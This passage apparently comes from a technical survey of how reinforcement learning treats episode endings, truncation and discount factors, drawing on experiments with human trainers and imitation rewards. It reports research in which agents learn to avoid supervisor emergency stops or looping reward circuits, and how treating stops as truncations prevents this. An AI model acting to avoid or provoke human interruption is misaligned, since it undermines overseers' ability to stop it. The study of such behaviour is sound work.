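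*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the distinction between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail. That ranking is hard to support because the survey also cites an experiment with 250,000 agents in which three other choices, including how to scale observations and how to adjust the learning rate, accounted for most of the variation in results.

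### When a person ends the episode

A supervisor who presses an emergency stop also ends a run early. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, examined what happens if the learner treats this as a true ending. They took a policy trained on demonstrations to control a simulated lunar lander, and fine-tuned it with a method that rewards staying close to the original policy. Being stopped carried no penalty, so the policy should have changed little, but the lander learned to avoid being stopped and its success rate collapsed.

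Ending the episode was itself a penalty, because a stopped agent can't earn any more reward. Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat an emergency stop as a truncation. If e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the update target changes from −e to −e + γv(s′). The agent still loses 1 point for the stop, but it no longer loses the value of what would have followed.

This is appropriate if the supervisor is present only during training. But a passenger who can interrupt a self-driving car whenever it drives badly is part of the car's working environment. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this case. Each action may add to a hidden cost C, and the probability that the observer ends the episode on a given step is

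p = 1/(1 + e^(b−C)),

where b represents the observer's patience. With b = 4, the risk is 1.8% per step when C is 0, 12% when C is 2 and 50% when C is 4. A mistake therefore raises the risk on every later step, so the car's current position alone can't predict whether the episode will continue. Including C in the state restores the Markov property. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that the agent needs no other information about the past to act optimally.

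The agent's objective is the total reward it collects before the observer stops it. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of 1 − p that changes with the agent's accumulated cost, C. With b = 4, the effective horizon is about 56 steps when C is 0, 8 steps when C is 2 and 2 steps when C is 4. If no action has a cost, the model reduces to an ordinary task with a constant γ, apart from its maximum episode length.

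The agent can't see C, so Tennenholtz and colleagues train neural networks to estimate it from the steps on which the observer did and did not intervene. They tested the method in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, collecting coins annoys a simulated passenger. In another, they asked five people to stop recorded drives that caused "continual discomfort", then trained a model on the 512 resulting stops to act as the passenger. The average rewards over five random seeds were as follows.

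| Method | Passenger who dislikes coins | Model of human passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Recurrent network with access to the history | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Standard method plus a fixed penalty for being stopped | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Estimated costs with a varying discount | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Estimated costs without the varying discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The recurrent network had all the information it needed in principle but did no better than the standard method, which suggests that explicitly estimating the costs helps learning. The varying discount improved results further. But with the model of human passengers, the advantage over a fixed penalty was smaller than the variation between seeds. That version also used a fixed model of people's decisions, so it did not test passengers who could change their minds as the car adapted.

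Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination is compatible with maximising reward, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more reward. This argument depends on their assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1. If all rewards were negative, the theorems of Martin and colleagues suggest that the agent would benefit from provoking the observer into stopping it.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar discount without stopping the run. When the agent violates a safety constraint, the method multiplies the weight of all later rewards by e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a violation of 0.5 reduces the weight of later rewards by 39%. The method still bootstraps at ordinary time limits.

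### Stopping early to save data

A learning program can also end an episode early when continuing is likely to teach it little. *The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, called LEAST. At each step, LEAST compares the estimated value of the agent's action with the median estimate at the same point in recent episodes. If the current estimate is too far below that median, LEAST resets the environment. It is slower to reset where the value estimates are still changing a lot, since the agent may have more to learn there.

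Liu and colleagues tested LEAST in mazes of three lengths with many dead ends, using five random seeds and a million training steps. In longer mazes, a standard agent's score fell to about 60 out of 100, while the score of an agent with LEAST stayed nearly level. Adding LEAST to three algorithms also sped up learning and improved final scores on four simulated robot tasks. But it could make scores vary more between runs, and the results were sensitive to its settings. On a four-legged robot, for example, the score was about 4,700 with an initial comparison set of 50 episodes and about 6,800 with 250.

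As published, the method changes which data the agent collects but not the objective. Its pseudocode stores each step without marking the stop as terminal, and the stated update always includes the value of the next state, so the stop works like a truncation. Marking it as terminal would change the objective, as it did for the lunar lander.

Even with the correct update, stopping early can affect what the agent learns. If the agent wrongly gives a promising route a low value, it may stop before collecting the data that would correct the mistake. The rule allows for changing estimates, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

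*Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a form of early stopping that changes the objective. The method trains language-model agents by running each task several times, while a separate model predicts after every action whether the run will succeed. Once the prediction is confident enough, the program stops the run and uses the predicted outcome as the reward. An agent can therefore earn a reward for a run that only looks likely to succeed. The program can require some runs of each task to finish, so that at least some rewards are based on actual results.

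Stopping too soon, because of a faulty stopping rule or a token limit that cuts off a language model's answer, can also make useful early actions look worthless. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) tested this by cutting off some runs at the third turn in tasks of up to ten turns. The more often it cut runs off, the lower the estimated benefit of early exploratory actions, because the runs ended before those actions could help.

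## Experiments with rewards from human trainers and from imitation learning

In most of the experiments so far, a designer wrote the reward function and could see whether its rewards were mostly positive or mostly negative. When the rewards come from a person pressing keys, or from a program that compares the agent with an expert, nobody chooses that balance. The time after an episode still counts as zero, so mostly positive rewards give the agent a reason to prolong the episode and mostly negative ones give it a reason to end it. Adding a positive or negative constant to every reward has the same effect.

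### Teaching a robot with two keys

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents whose only rewards came from people. They recruited paid trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to teach a simulated robot "to find the water as fast as possible". The robot moved about every 0.8 seconds on a grid of 30 cells, and the shortest path to the water took 19 steps. One key gave +1 and the other −1. The trainers knew the keys only as reward and punishment, and knew that pressing faster made the feedback stronger. They could choose their own teaching strategy.

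The researchers' earlier method, TAMER, attributed each key press to what the robot had been doing 0.15 to 0.4 seconds before. TAMER trained a model on these data to predict the trainer's reward for every action in every cell, and the agent used the predictions as its reward function. The agent knew the layout of the grid and updated the value of every cell about 40 times per step. Its behaviour was therefore close to optimal for the trainer's latest feedback, so if it failed to reach the water, the likely cause was its objective rather than slow learning.

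Knox and Stone randomly gave each trainer an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped once the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

Knox and Stone expected trainers to give mostly positive feedback. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers had given more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when agents usually perform worst. Knox and Stone also reviewed 46 trainers from their own earlier studies and found that 45 had given more reward than punishment. Eight of them were teaching agents that couldn't clear even ten lines in a game of Tetris.

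### Loops worth more than the goal

If a trainer gives enough positive reward, the robot can earn a positive total by walking in a circle, a route Knox and Stone call a *positive circuit*. As in the earlier example of waiting instead of finishing, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth 50 at γ = 0.99 but 1.7 at γ = 0.7. If the robot is next to the water and can also join the loop, it should step into the water only if that step earns more than the loop is worth. Without discounting, no finite reward for the last step is large enough.

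Knox and Stone show the success rates only in a chart, but most of the numbers can be worked out from their significance tests. The robot reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at γ = 0.7, 5 of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1 of 7 at γ = 1. A gap as large as that between γ = 0 and γ = 1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0006).

After training, the researchers searched each trainer's reward model for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of 42 models (83.3%). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, their first paper on the experiment, gives the same count, but the 2014 article's preview of its results gives 86.6%. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, another of their papers, gives 66.7%. In the first paper and the 2014 article, 66.7% is the share of trainers whose feedback was mostly positive.

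The 83.3% is the share of agents that would avoid the water if they maximised undiscounted reward. Many of these agents had a γ below 1 and did well. All ten trainers at γ = 0 created positive circuits, but their robots all reached the water every time because a myopic agent doesn't add up the rewards around a loop.

Some trainers seem to have adapted to the agent. At γ = 0 all trainers gave mostly positive feedback, while at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave mostly negative feedback. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." At every discount factor, robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than robots that did. Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit.

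Because trainers react to the agent, this experiment cannot separate the effect of γ from the effect of changed feedback. Knox and Stone also ran a test with fixed feedback. They took 19 reward models from an earlier study, in which people had taught a simulated car to climb a hill by rocking back and forth, and trained new agents on these models with different discount factors. The agents ended up with the worst possible score, failing to reach the top within 400 steps, with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. With every model, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it did better by its own objective even though it did worse at the task. However, the original trainers had taught myopic agents, so their feedback may have suited γ = 0 best.

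These results may explain why earlier projects using human feedback mostly set γ between 0 and 0.9, as Knox and Stone found, even though designers who write their own reward functions rarely set it below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away had a weight of about 0.13.

### Sending the robot back to the start

In the next experiment, the robot returned to its starting cell when it reached the water, and the agent treated this as an ordinary move. The last step, which earns R, was previously worth R alone and is now worth R + γV(start), where V(start) is the value of the starting cell. A generous trainer raises V(start) along with the value of any loop, so the robot no longer gives up all future reward by finishing. With γ close to 1, it should prefer the route to the water as long as that route earns more per step than any loop.

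The robot reached the water five times for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The drop at γ = 1 is unsurprising because undiscounted sums can grow without limit in an endless task. None of the differences between discount factors was statistically significant, although the one between 0.99 and 1 came close (p = 0.057). Generous feedback was no longer associated with failure, and for γ up to 0.9, more successful trainers tended to give more reward relative to punishment.

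These numbers alone are weak evidence that restarting helped, because Knox and Stone ran the two experiments at different times with different people. At γ = 1, success rose from 1 of 7 to 12 of 23, a gap that could also easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10).

A myopic agent also did well, but it learns only which actions the trainer approves of, so the trainer has to teach each part of the route. With a higher γ, the agent can learn where the goal is and work out a route for itself. Knox and Stone tested this on the robots that had learned the task. They first started each robot in ten cells away from the shortest path, and 18 of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 reached the water from every cell. This result is harder to interpret because the robots may have had different amounts of experience of those cells. The researchers then blocked the shortest path near the water. Nine of the 19 robots with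 γ = 0.99 found a way round, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9, 1 of 12 at γ = 1 and none at lower values.

### Adding a pit and a weaker planner

An agent can keep recalculating the value of every state when there are only 30. In larger tasks, most algorithms mainly update states close to the agent. Knox and Stone built a planner that does this by repeatedly simulating 40-step routes from the robot's current cell. When γ was 0.99 and the robot returned to the start after reaching the water, using this planner raised the median time to first reach the water from 70 steps to 250.

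Knox and Stone suspect that positive feedback caused this as well. Every value started at zero and most rewards were positive, so cells near the robot soon looked better than cells it hadn't considered. The robot stayed in familiar places, and the trainer had no chance to reward moves near the water. The local planner also made fewer updates per step, but the researchers doubt that this mattered much, because even four times as many updates would have extended its exhaustive search by less than one step.

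With the local planner, overall success did not clearly differ between returning to the start and ending the episode. But robots that returned to the start may have been less likely to get worse after a perfect run. Four of 11 later took a longer route or failed to arrive, compared with 7 of 9 when the water ended the episode (p = 0.09).

In the last experiment, the researchers added a pit closer to the start than the water. Without the pit, a trainer could punish every step, and the robot would hurry to the water to escape punishment. The same strategy would teach the robot to jump into the pit if there was one. The researchers randomly assigned trainers to four versions of the task, all with γ = 0.99. The following numbers of robots, inferred from the researchers' significance tests, reached the water at least ten times in 450 steps.

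| Cells the agent updates | Water and pit lead back to the start | Water and pit end the episode |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 of 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Mostly nearby ones | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The first row (p < 0.0001) is the best evidence that restarting helps, because the trainers came from the same pool and the conditions differed only in how they treated the ending. When the episode ended at the water or the pit, the weaker planner did better than the stronger one (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone think this is because the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. With the weaker planner, the difference between restarting and ending the episode could be due to chance (p = 0.44).

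They also repeated the car test with the saved reward models, sending the car back to the start when it reached the top. The agents did better than in the episodic version at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by up to 153 steps per run (at γ = 0.99). The agents still performed poorly above γ = 0.9, perhaps because this algorithm also favoured nearby states.

All live training used versions of one small grid, with at most 23 trainers in a group. Knox and Stone caution that a different interface, different instructions or different values for the keys might change the results. They recommend a low γ for current applications, and for research they recommend continuing tasks with a high γ. They favour myopia for its performance, not as a possible safety measure.

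### Imitation rewards with a built-in sign

In adversarial imitation learning, rewards come from a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. Researchers commonly turn D into a reward in one of three ways.

| Reward | Possible values | Value at D = 0.5 | Effect if the time after the end counts as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | Zero or positive | 0.69 | Favours staying |
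| log D | Zero or negative | −0.69 | Favours leaving |
| log D − log(1−D) | Positive or negative | 0 | Depends on how expert-like the agent's steps look |

These built-in preferences are known as *survival bias* and *termination bias*. Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could perform with survival bias alone. They fixed D at 0.5 and trained Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with the reward −log(1−D). The robot received the same positive reward on every step and no information about the expert. It still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the expert.

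The same bias does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In Kostrikov and colleagues' three-state example, the agent can go back once before moving on to the goal. Whether this detour pays depends on how often the expert and the agent make each move. The expert makes the first move once in every two steps, and an agent that takes one detour makes it twice in four, so D is 0.5. The agent makes the final move only once in four steps, so D is 2/3. With −log(1−D), the first move earns about 0.63 times as much as the final one. The detour is worth taking if

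(1−γ²)/γ < 0.63, or γ > 0.73.

But the agent's behaviour changes D. If the agent stops finishing, the final move appears only in the expert's data, so D for that move rises towards 1 and its reward grows without limit. In principle, this should make the agent finish again. At γ = 0.9, looping for ever from the second state is worth 3.3, so finishing is better once D for the final move is above 0.96. At γ = 0.99, looping is worth 34.5, and D would have to be within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Programs often cap the reward to keep training stable, so the reward for finishing may never get that high.

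Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm, which had to reach a particular block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. People provided 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. When the reward was −log(1−D) during the episode and zero after it ended, the agent completely failed to learn from the demonstrations.

### Learning what the end is worth

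Kostrikov and colleagues address this by having the discriminator set a reward for the absorbing state. When an episode ends, the program adds a step in which the agent stays in that state, and an extra input marks the state as absorbing. The discriminator trains on these steps from both the expert and the agent. If the expert finishes more often than the agent, the discriminator scores these steps as expert-like, which raises the reward for finishing.

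In the three-state example, suppose the discriminator can't tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations in the absorbing state, so D is 0.5 there. At γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards after the episode ends then add up to 0.99 × 0.69/0.01, or about 69, twice the value of looping. The researchers tried adding this sum directly to the last reward, but training was much less stable than when the agent learned the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping. With the learned reward, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks from the same human demonstrations.

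They report that the third formula also needs this correction in tasks where the expert tries to survive, because early in training the discriminator easily identifies the agent's steps, which makes most rewards negative. Their method also needed about a tenth as many environment steps as earlier methods, but that improvement came from reusing past experience, so it is not evidence for the absorbing-state reward.

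Some designers still correct for early endings by hand. *HuMBLE* (2026), which uses human motion to train humanoid robots, adds a constant positive reward to every step to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive. This suits tasks like walking without falling, but the designer has to know in advance that longer episodes are better.

### When some endings are failures

A single learned reward for the absorbing state can be a problem if an episode can end in success or failure. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this on five small gridworlds. Two of them, Empty and DoorKey, end only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure:

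- GoToDoor has four doors of different colours. Opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
- RedBlueDoors requires the agent to open a red door and then a blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still closed.
- DistShift ends when the agent reaches the goal or touches lava.

The agents learned from 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. Jena and colleagues ran every method with three random seeds and tested each trained agent 20 times. The success rates were as follows.

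| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1−D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1−D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the reward −log(1−D), the agents reached the time limit in every environment. Jena and colleagues explain this with an idealised discriminator that gives the same reward for every expert action and zero for any other. An agent that follows the expert until just before the goal can then alternate between non-expert and expert actions forever. This gives a higher discounted return than finishing when γ is above 0.618. The threshold is lower than in the three-state example because the last step earns no more than any other expert step.

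The constant penalty was enough to solve Empty without any expert data. In GoToDoor, it should lead the agent to the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues report a success rate of 25% in their text but 38% in their table.

The agents with a learned absorbing-state reward also succeeded in GoToDoor about as often as if they had picked a door at random. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the absorbing state being the same however the episode ends. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.5 in that state, the agent gets a total discounted reward of about 69 after the episode ends, whichever door it opens. If the discriminator gives 0.69 for opening the red door and zero for opening another, the choice of door changes the return by only about 1%, a difference that errors in the agent's estimates can easily hide.

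In this test, Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method, which, unlike the original, did not reuse past experience. They suggest that unstable learning of the absorbing-state reward may have slowed this version down, so the shared absorbing state may not be the only cause of the poor results.

Jena and colleagues recommend the third formula, log D − log(1−D), without an absorbing-state reward. They prove that, with an ideal discriminator, finishing the task then earns more than looping or stopping early at any discount factor, because every non-expert action has a negative reward. But the formula's advantage over log D is small in some of the tests. In GoToDoor, the 97% and 93% results differ by about two runs out of 60. The proof also doesn't cover the start of training, when a real discriminator may give mostly negative rewards to anything the agent does. Kostrikov and colleagues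 saw agents end episodes early at this stage in survival tasks, which Jena and colleagues did not test.

*Arrive and Survive* (2026) reports a related error in agents that learn to reach goals without a reward function. Such an agent learns which places it is likely to reach later by comparing the futures it has observed. If a crash ends the episode, the rest of that future is missing from the data. A state from which half of all runs crash can therefore look as good as a safe one if the surviving runs go to the same places. The proposed correction accounts for how much of the future is lost to crashes, and it improved both survival and goal-reaching in simulated navigation and walking tasks. Time limits remain a problem because the method counts a run that stops before any failure as having survived.

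### Removing the ending or pricing it

Sending the agent back to the start and rewarding the absorbing state both replace the zero that normally follows the last reward.

| Treatment of the end | What the agent adds to the last reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ending | 0 |
| Return to the start | γ × the value of the starting state |
| Reward r in the absorbing state | γr/(1−γ) |

Knox and Stone point out that the episodic and continuing versions of the task are equivalent if the total discounted reward in the absorbing state equals the value of starting again. This requires a reward of r = (1−γ)V(start) at each step in the absorbing state. They considered giving that state a positive reward but did not test it.

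The remedies differ in how they set the value of ending an episode. With restarts, this value comes from the agent's own estimates and rises automatically as a trainer becomes more generous. If the trainer adds 0.2 to every reward at γ = 0.99, the value of looping forever rises by 20, and so does V(start). A fixed absorbing-state reward would soon be out of date, while a learned one can adjust but needs demonstrations of the expert finishing, which a trainer who gives feedback with two keys doesn't provide.

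A restart also makes later attempts count towards the agent's return. This suited Knox and Stone's task, because a robot that finds the water quickly can collect the reward more often. But as in the earlier comparison of long and short episodes, the agent may do worse on one attempt to start the next sooner, which is a mistake if the job happens only once. An absorbing-state reward based on the expert's behaviour doesn't need later attempts to count.

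Neither remedy distinguishes success from failure after an episode ends, so the difference has to come from earlier rewards. In the pit experiment, trainers could punish the robot for entering the pit, and 11 of 15 taught it to reach the water repeatedly. A designer using a learned absorbing-state reward could create separate absorbing states for the red door and the others, but the program would then have to detect which kind of ending had occurred.

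Neither remedy suits an emergency stop, which the learner should treat as a truncation. Pronovost and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this, in addition to the lunar lander's collapse. Their fine-tuning method assumes that actions have the same consequences as they did for the original policy, and marking an emergency stop as terminal breaks that assumption.

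## Experiments that change the discount factor in simulated tasks

Knox and Stone judged their robots by whether they reached the water, whatever discount factor γ the agents used. Research on simulated tasks also often trains agents on one objective and scores them on another. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) points out that most successful algorithms maximise discounted reward in training, while the usual benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots, score agents on undiscounted reward.

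Discounted and undiscounted reward can rank the same policies differently, as the earlier worked examples show. To find out whether γ is acting as part of the goal or as a tuning parameter, an experimenter can score every agent on undiscounted reward and change only the γ used in training. Agents trained at γ = 1 are trained to maximise that score directly. If agents trained at γ = 0.99 outscore them, the γ = 1 agents have failed to find the best policy, and the lower γ must have made learning easier. A poor score at a low γ is harder to interpret, because the agent may have learned a short-sighted goal well or may have learned badly.

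Using Q-learning on a small problem, Dewanto and Gallagher found that higher values of γ slowed learning and lower values led to policies with a worse average reward.

### Discounting only the critic

PPO, the algorithm from the time-limit experiments, trains two neural networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates values. The program uses these values to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the discount factors for the objective, the actor's updates and the critic. In theory all three should be equal, but programmers usually discount only the critic.

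Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on simulated robots and scored it on total undiscounted reward. They set the critic's γ to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1, tuned the learning rate separately for each version and averaged 30 runs. The best γ was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered the score. Hidden time limits can't explain these results, because the agents could see the time.

Noise is one likely reason why discount factors below 1 do better. If each reward contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in a 1,000-step return has a standard deviation of about 32 at γ = 1 and about 7 at γ = 0.99. To reduce this effect, Zhang and colleagues trained the critic by bootstrapping after a single step. This improved the results at γ = 1 in four tasks, but values below 1 still did better.

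Zhang and colleagues then gave the critic extra data by returning the simulator to states the robot had visited and trying more actions there. At γ = 0.99 the extra data did little harm, but at γ = 1 it significantly lowered performance in four of the six tasks. The training targets for this data depended on the critic's predictions for states it had not trained on, so they infer that these predictions get worse when the critic has to predict rewards further into the future. They suggest that a longer horizon makes it harder for the network to learn useful features of the environment.

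### The discount term that programs leave out

To raise the discounted return from the start of an episode, policy-gradient methods such as PPO should adjust the actor's parameters in this direction:

expected sum over t of γᵗ × ψ(Sₜ, Aₜ) × Q(Sₜ, Aₜ).

Here ψ is the change in parameters that makes the chosen action more likely, and Q is the expected discounted return after that action. The factor γᵗ gives later decisions less weight because they contribute less to the discounted return from the start of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 has a weight of 0.007, so an agent that followed the formula would learn very little from decisions late in an episode.

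Most policy gradient implementations keep the discount inside Q but drop the γᵗ factor that should weight the update at each time step. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that people have often mistaken the resulting update for the gradient of the discounted return. Nota and Thomas (2019) prove in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that this update need not be the gradient of any objective.

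Their proof uses an agent with two decisions. It continues past the first with probability p, and then collects a reward of 1 with probability q. Without γᵗ, the update treats a small increase in p as worth γq per unit and a small increase in q as worth p per unit. Now change the policy in a loop:

- Raise p from 0 to 1 while q is 0, for no gain.
- Raise q from 0 to 1, for a gain of 1.
- Lower p back to 0, for a loss of γ.
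- Lower q back to 0, for no loss.

The policy is back where it started, but the gains add up to 1 − γ. With a real objective they would add up to zero, because the objective would have the same value at the start and end. Restoring γᵗ makes an increase in q worth γp, and the total is then zero. Nota and Thomas show the same thing by comparing second derivatives.

They also show that the shortened update raises the discounted value of every state the agent visits, with a weight of 1 on the starting state and 1 − γ on each later visit. The update does not account for how a new policy would change which states the agent visits. As γ approaches 1, it approaches the correct gradient for undiscounted reward.

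Leaving γᵗ out of the update can lead to the worst possible policy in some tasks. In another example, an agent with γ = 0 chooses twice between two actions and must use the same probabilities both times. The first action gives +1 on the first choice and −2 on the second, followed by +100. The second action gives −1, then +2, followed by −100. Always taking the first action is best with or without discounting, with a discounted return of 1 and an undiscounted return of 99. But without γᵗ, the update weights both choices equally. The first action's immediate reward is 2 higher than the second's on the first choice and 4 lower on the second, so every update makes the first action less likely. The policy approaches always taking the second action, which has an undiscounted return of −99.

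Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 in longer tasks. The agent cannot treat the two choices differently. This restriction is less artificial than it may look, because a neural network that uses the same parameters in many states has a milder form of it.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight leave out γᵗ, but only one of the eight original papers mentions the omission, and two make false claims about the gradient. This doesn't show that all eight algorithms can fail as in the example, because the proof covers the basic update with exact values and data from the current policy. Several of the algorithms reuse old data, limit how far the policy can move or add a bonus for varied behaviour. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without γᵗ work well in practice and say the reason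 is still unknown.

In a second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues made the discounted return itself the goal. They propose that dropping the γᵗ factor helps because the network learns better features when it trains on the whole episode. They also built tasks in which the sign of the reward flips after a certain step, so that late experience differs from early experience. The version with γᵗ did better on these tasks.

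### Why a shorter horizon can protect against bad estimates

A lower γ can also help when an agent has little data. Suppose an agent must pick one of two machines and run it until it breaks. Machine A gives a reward of 1 per step and machine B gives 0.8. Each has a 10% chance of breaking after each step, so the expected total reward is 10 for A and 8 for B. The agent must estimate each machine's chance of breaking from ten trial steps on that machine.

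The agent picks the better machine, A, 66% of the time with γ = 0.99 and 97% of the time with γ = 0.5. In about a third of cases, B doesn't break during its trial, so it seems perfectly safe. The agent with γ = 0.99 then values B at 80, compared with about 9 for A if A broke once. With γ = 0.5, the values are 1.6 for B and 1.8 for A. The agent with γ = 0.99 would need roughly 1,000 trial steps on each machine to choose as reliably as the agent with γ = 0.5.

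But the short horizon is a mistake if B really is safer. With a 5% risk of breaking, B is worth 16 in total, but an agent with γ = 0.5 would choose A even with exact estimates of both risks. The best training γ therefore depends on how much data the agent has, even when the goal stays the same.

This effect is called *regularisation*, restricting what a learner can conclude so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in its data. At γ = 0, errors in the estimated transitions can't change the agent's choice. As γ rises, more policies can look best by chance. Zhang and Ross cite *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang and colleagues, 2015) for the finding that a larger γ makes the set of policies more complex. They also cite *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) for the finding that a larger γ can make agents generalise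 worse from limited data. According to *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Amit and colleagues also showed that lowering γ in several bootstrapping methods amounts to adding an explicit regularisation term.

Lowering γ is a crude form of regularisation, though, because it corrects the agent's estimates just as strongly where the agent already has plenty of data. Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 has the same effect on planning as keeping it at 0.99 and adding a 9% chance that the episode ends at each step. This is like adding one imaginary trial that ended the episode for an action the agent has tried 10 times, or 100 such trials for an action it has tried 1,000 times. Wang and colleagues report a related criticism by Rathnam and colleagues (2024), who found that lowering γ everywhere can build uneven and unwanted assumptions about the environment into the agent's estimates.

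### Training without a discount

If γ is only a tuning parameter, an algorithm that maximises average reward directly might not need it. Zhang and Ross tested this with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

The theory behind TRPO guarantees that a new policy is better if its estimated gain exceeds a penalty for the size of the change. Measured per step, this penalty grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ), so the guarantee becomes useless as γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross derive a finite penalty for average reward, which depends on how quickly the agent can get from one state to another.

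ATRPO estimates the average reward g and subtracts it from every reward. The critic learns the bias h, the long-run surplus from each state, by moving its estimate towards r − g + h(s′). Average reward needs a continuing task, so a robot that falls loses 100 points and carries on from a random starting state.

Zhang and Ross trained three simulated robots with TRPO and ATRPO for 10 million steps, using ten random seeds. They scored both algorithms on the undiscounted reward collected before the robot fell or reached a time limit, which was 1,000 steps in one test and 10,000 in another. On HalfCheetah, the easiest task, TRPO with its best γ did as well as ATRPO. On the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid, ATRPO did much better. With the 1,000-step limit, its Humanoid score was 50% higher than that of the best TRPO version, and with the 10,000-step limit it was 913% higher.

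The best γ for TRPO was 0.99 on HalfCheetah and Ant but 0.95 on Humanoid, which gives an effective horizon of only 20 steps. In the 10,000-step test, the Humanoid trained by TRPO with γ = 0.95 fell after a median of 452.5 steps, and its longest run lasted 4,806. The Humanoid trained by ATRPO completed all 10,000 steps with every seed. In its best run, the TRPO Humanoid started faster than the ATRPO one but moved more erratically before it fell.

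The penalty for falling doesn't explain the difference, because TRPO received the same penalty and performed about as well when falls ended its training episodes. But ATRPO both removes TRPO's discount and subtracts the average reward, which Naik's 2024 thesis found to help discounted algorithms too. Setting γ to 1 in ordinary TRPO doesn't give the same algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the new objective and how much from easier value estimates.

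### Combining many discount factors

Another option is to learn values for several discount factors at once. Fedus and colleagues (2019) used this idea to build hyperbolic values from many exponential ones. It works because a hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential weights:

1/(1 + κD) = average of (x^κ)^D over all x from 0 to 1.

For κ = 0.2, ten evenly spaced values of x give discount factors from 0.55 to 0.99. The average weight they give a reward 30 steps away is 0.140, close to the exact hyperbolic weight of 0.143.

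The average of the ten value estimates is a policy's hyperbolic value only if all ten are estimates for that policy. Ten separate Q-learners would each estimate the value of acting optimally for their own γ, so their average could mix the values of ten different plans. Even with an exact hyperbolic value, an agent can change its plans in the way Strotz described.

### Letting the agent learn its own discount

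Wang and colleagues instead let γ vary with the state. Their method, AdaGamma, trains a small neural network to choose a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. The axioms discussed earlier allow a state-dependent discount as part of a goal, but AdaGamma uses it to aid learning.

If this network is trained to reduce the critic's prediction error, it can do so by lowering γ, which makes the target easier to predict without helping the agent act better. The error is the gap between the critic's estimate for a state and the target r + γv(s′), so a lower γ reduces the effect of noise in the next state's estimate. Suppose noise makes that estimate vary between 80 and 120. This moves the target up or down by 19.8 when γ = 0.99, by 18 when γ = 0.9, and not at all when γ = 0.

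AdaGamma compares r + γv(s′) with a separate target, calculated from the next few rewards and the estimated value of the state after them. This target uses a reference discount that the network can't change directly. If the reward is 1, the next state's value is 50 and the separate target is 48, then r + γv(s′) matches the target when γ is 0.94, and a lower γ would increase the error.

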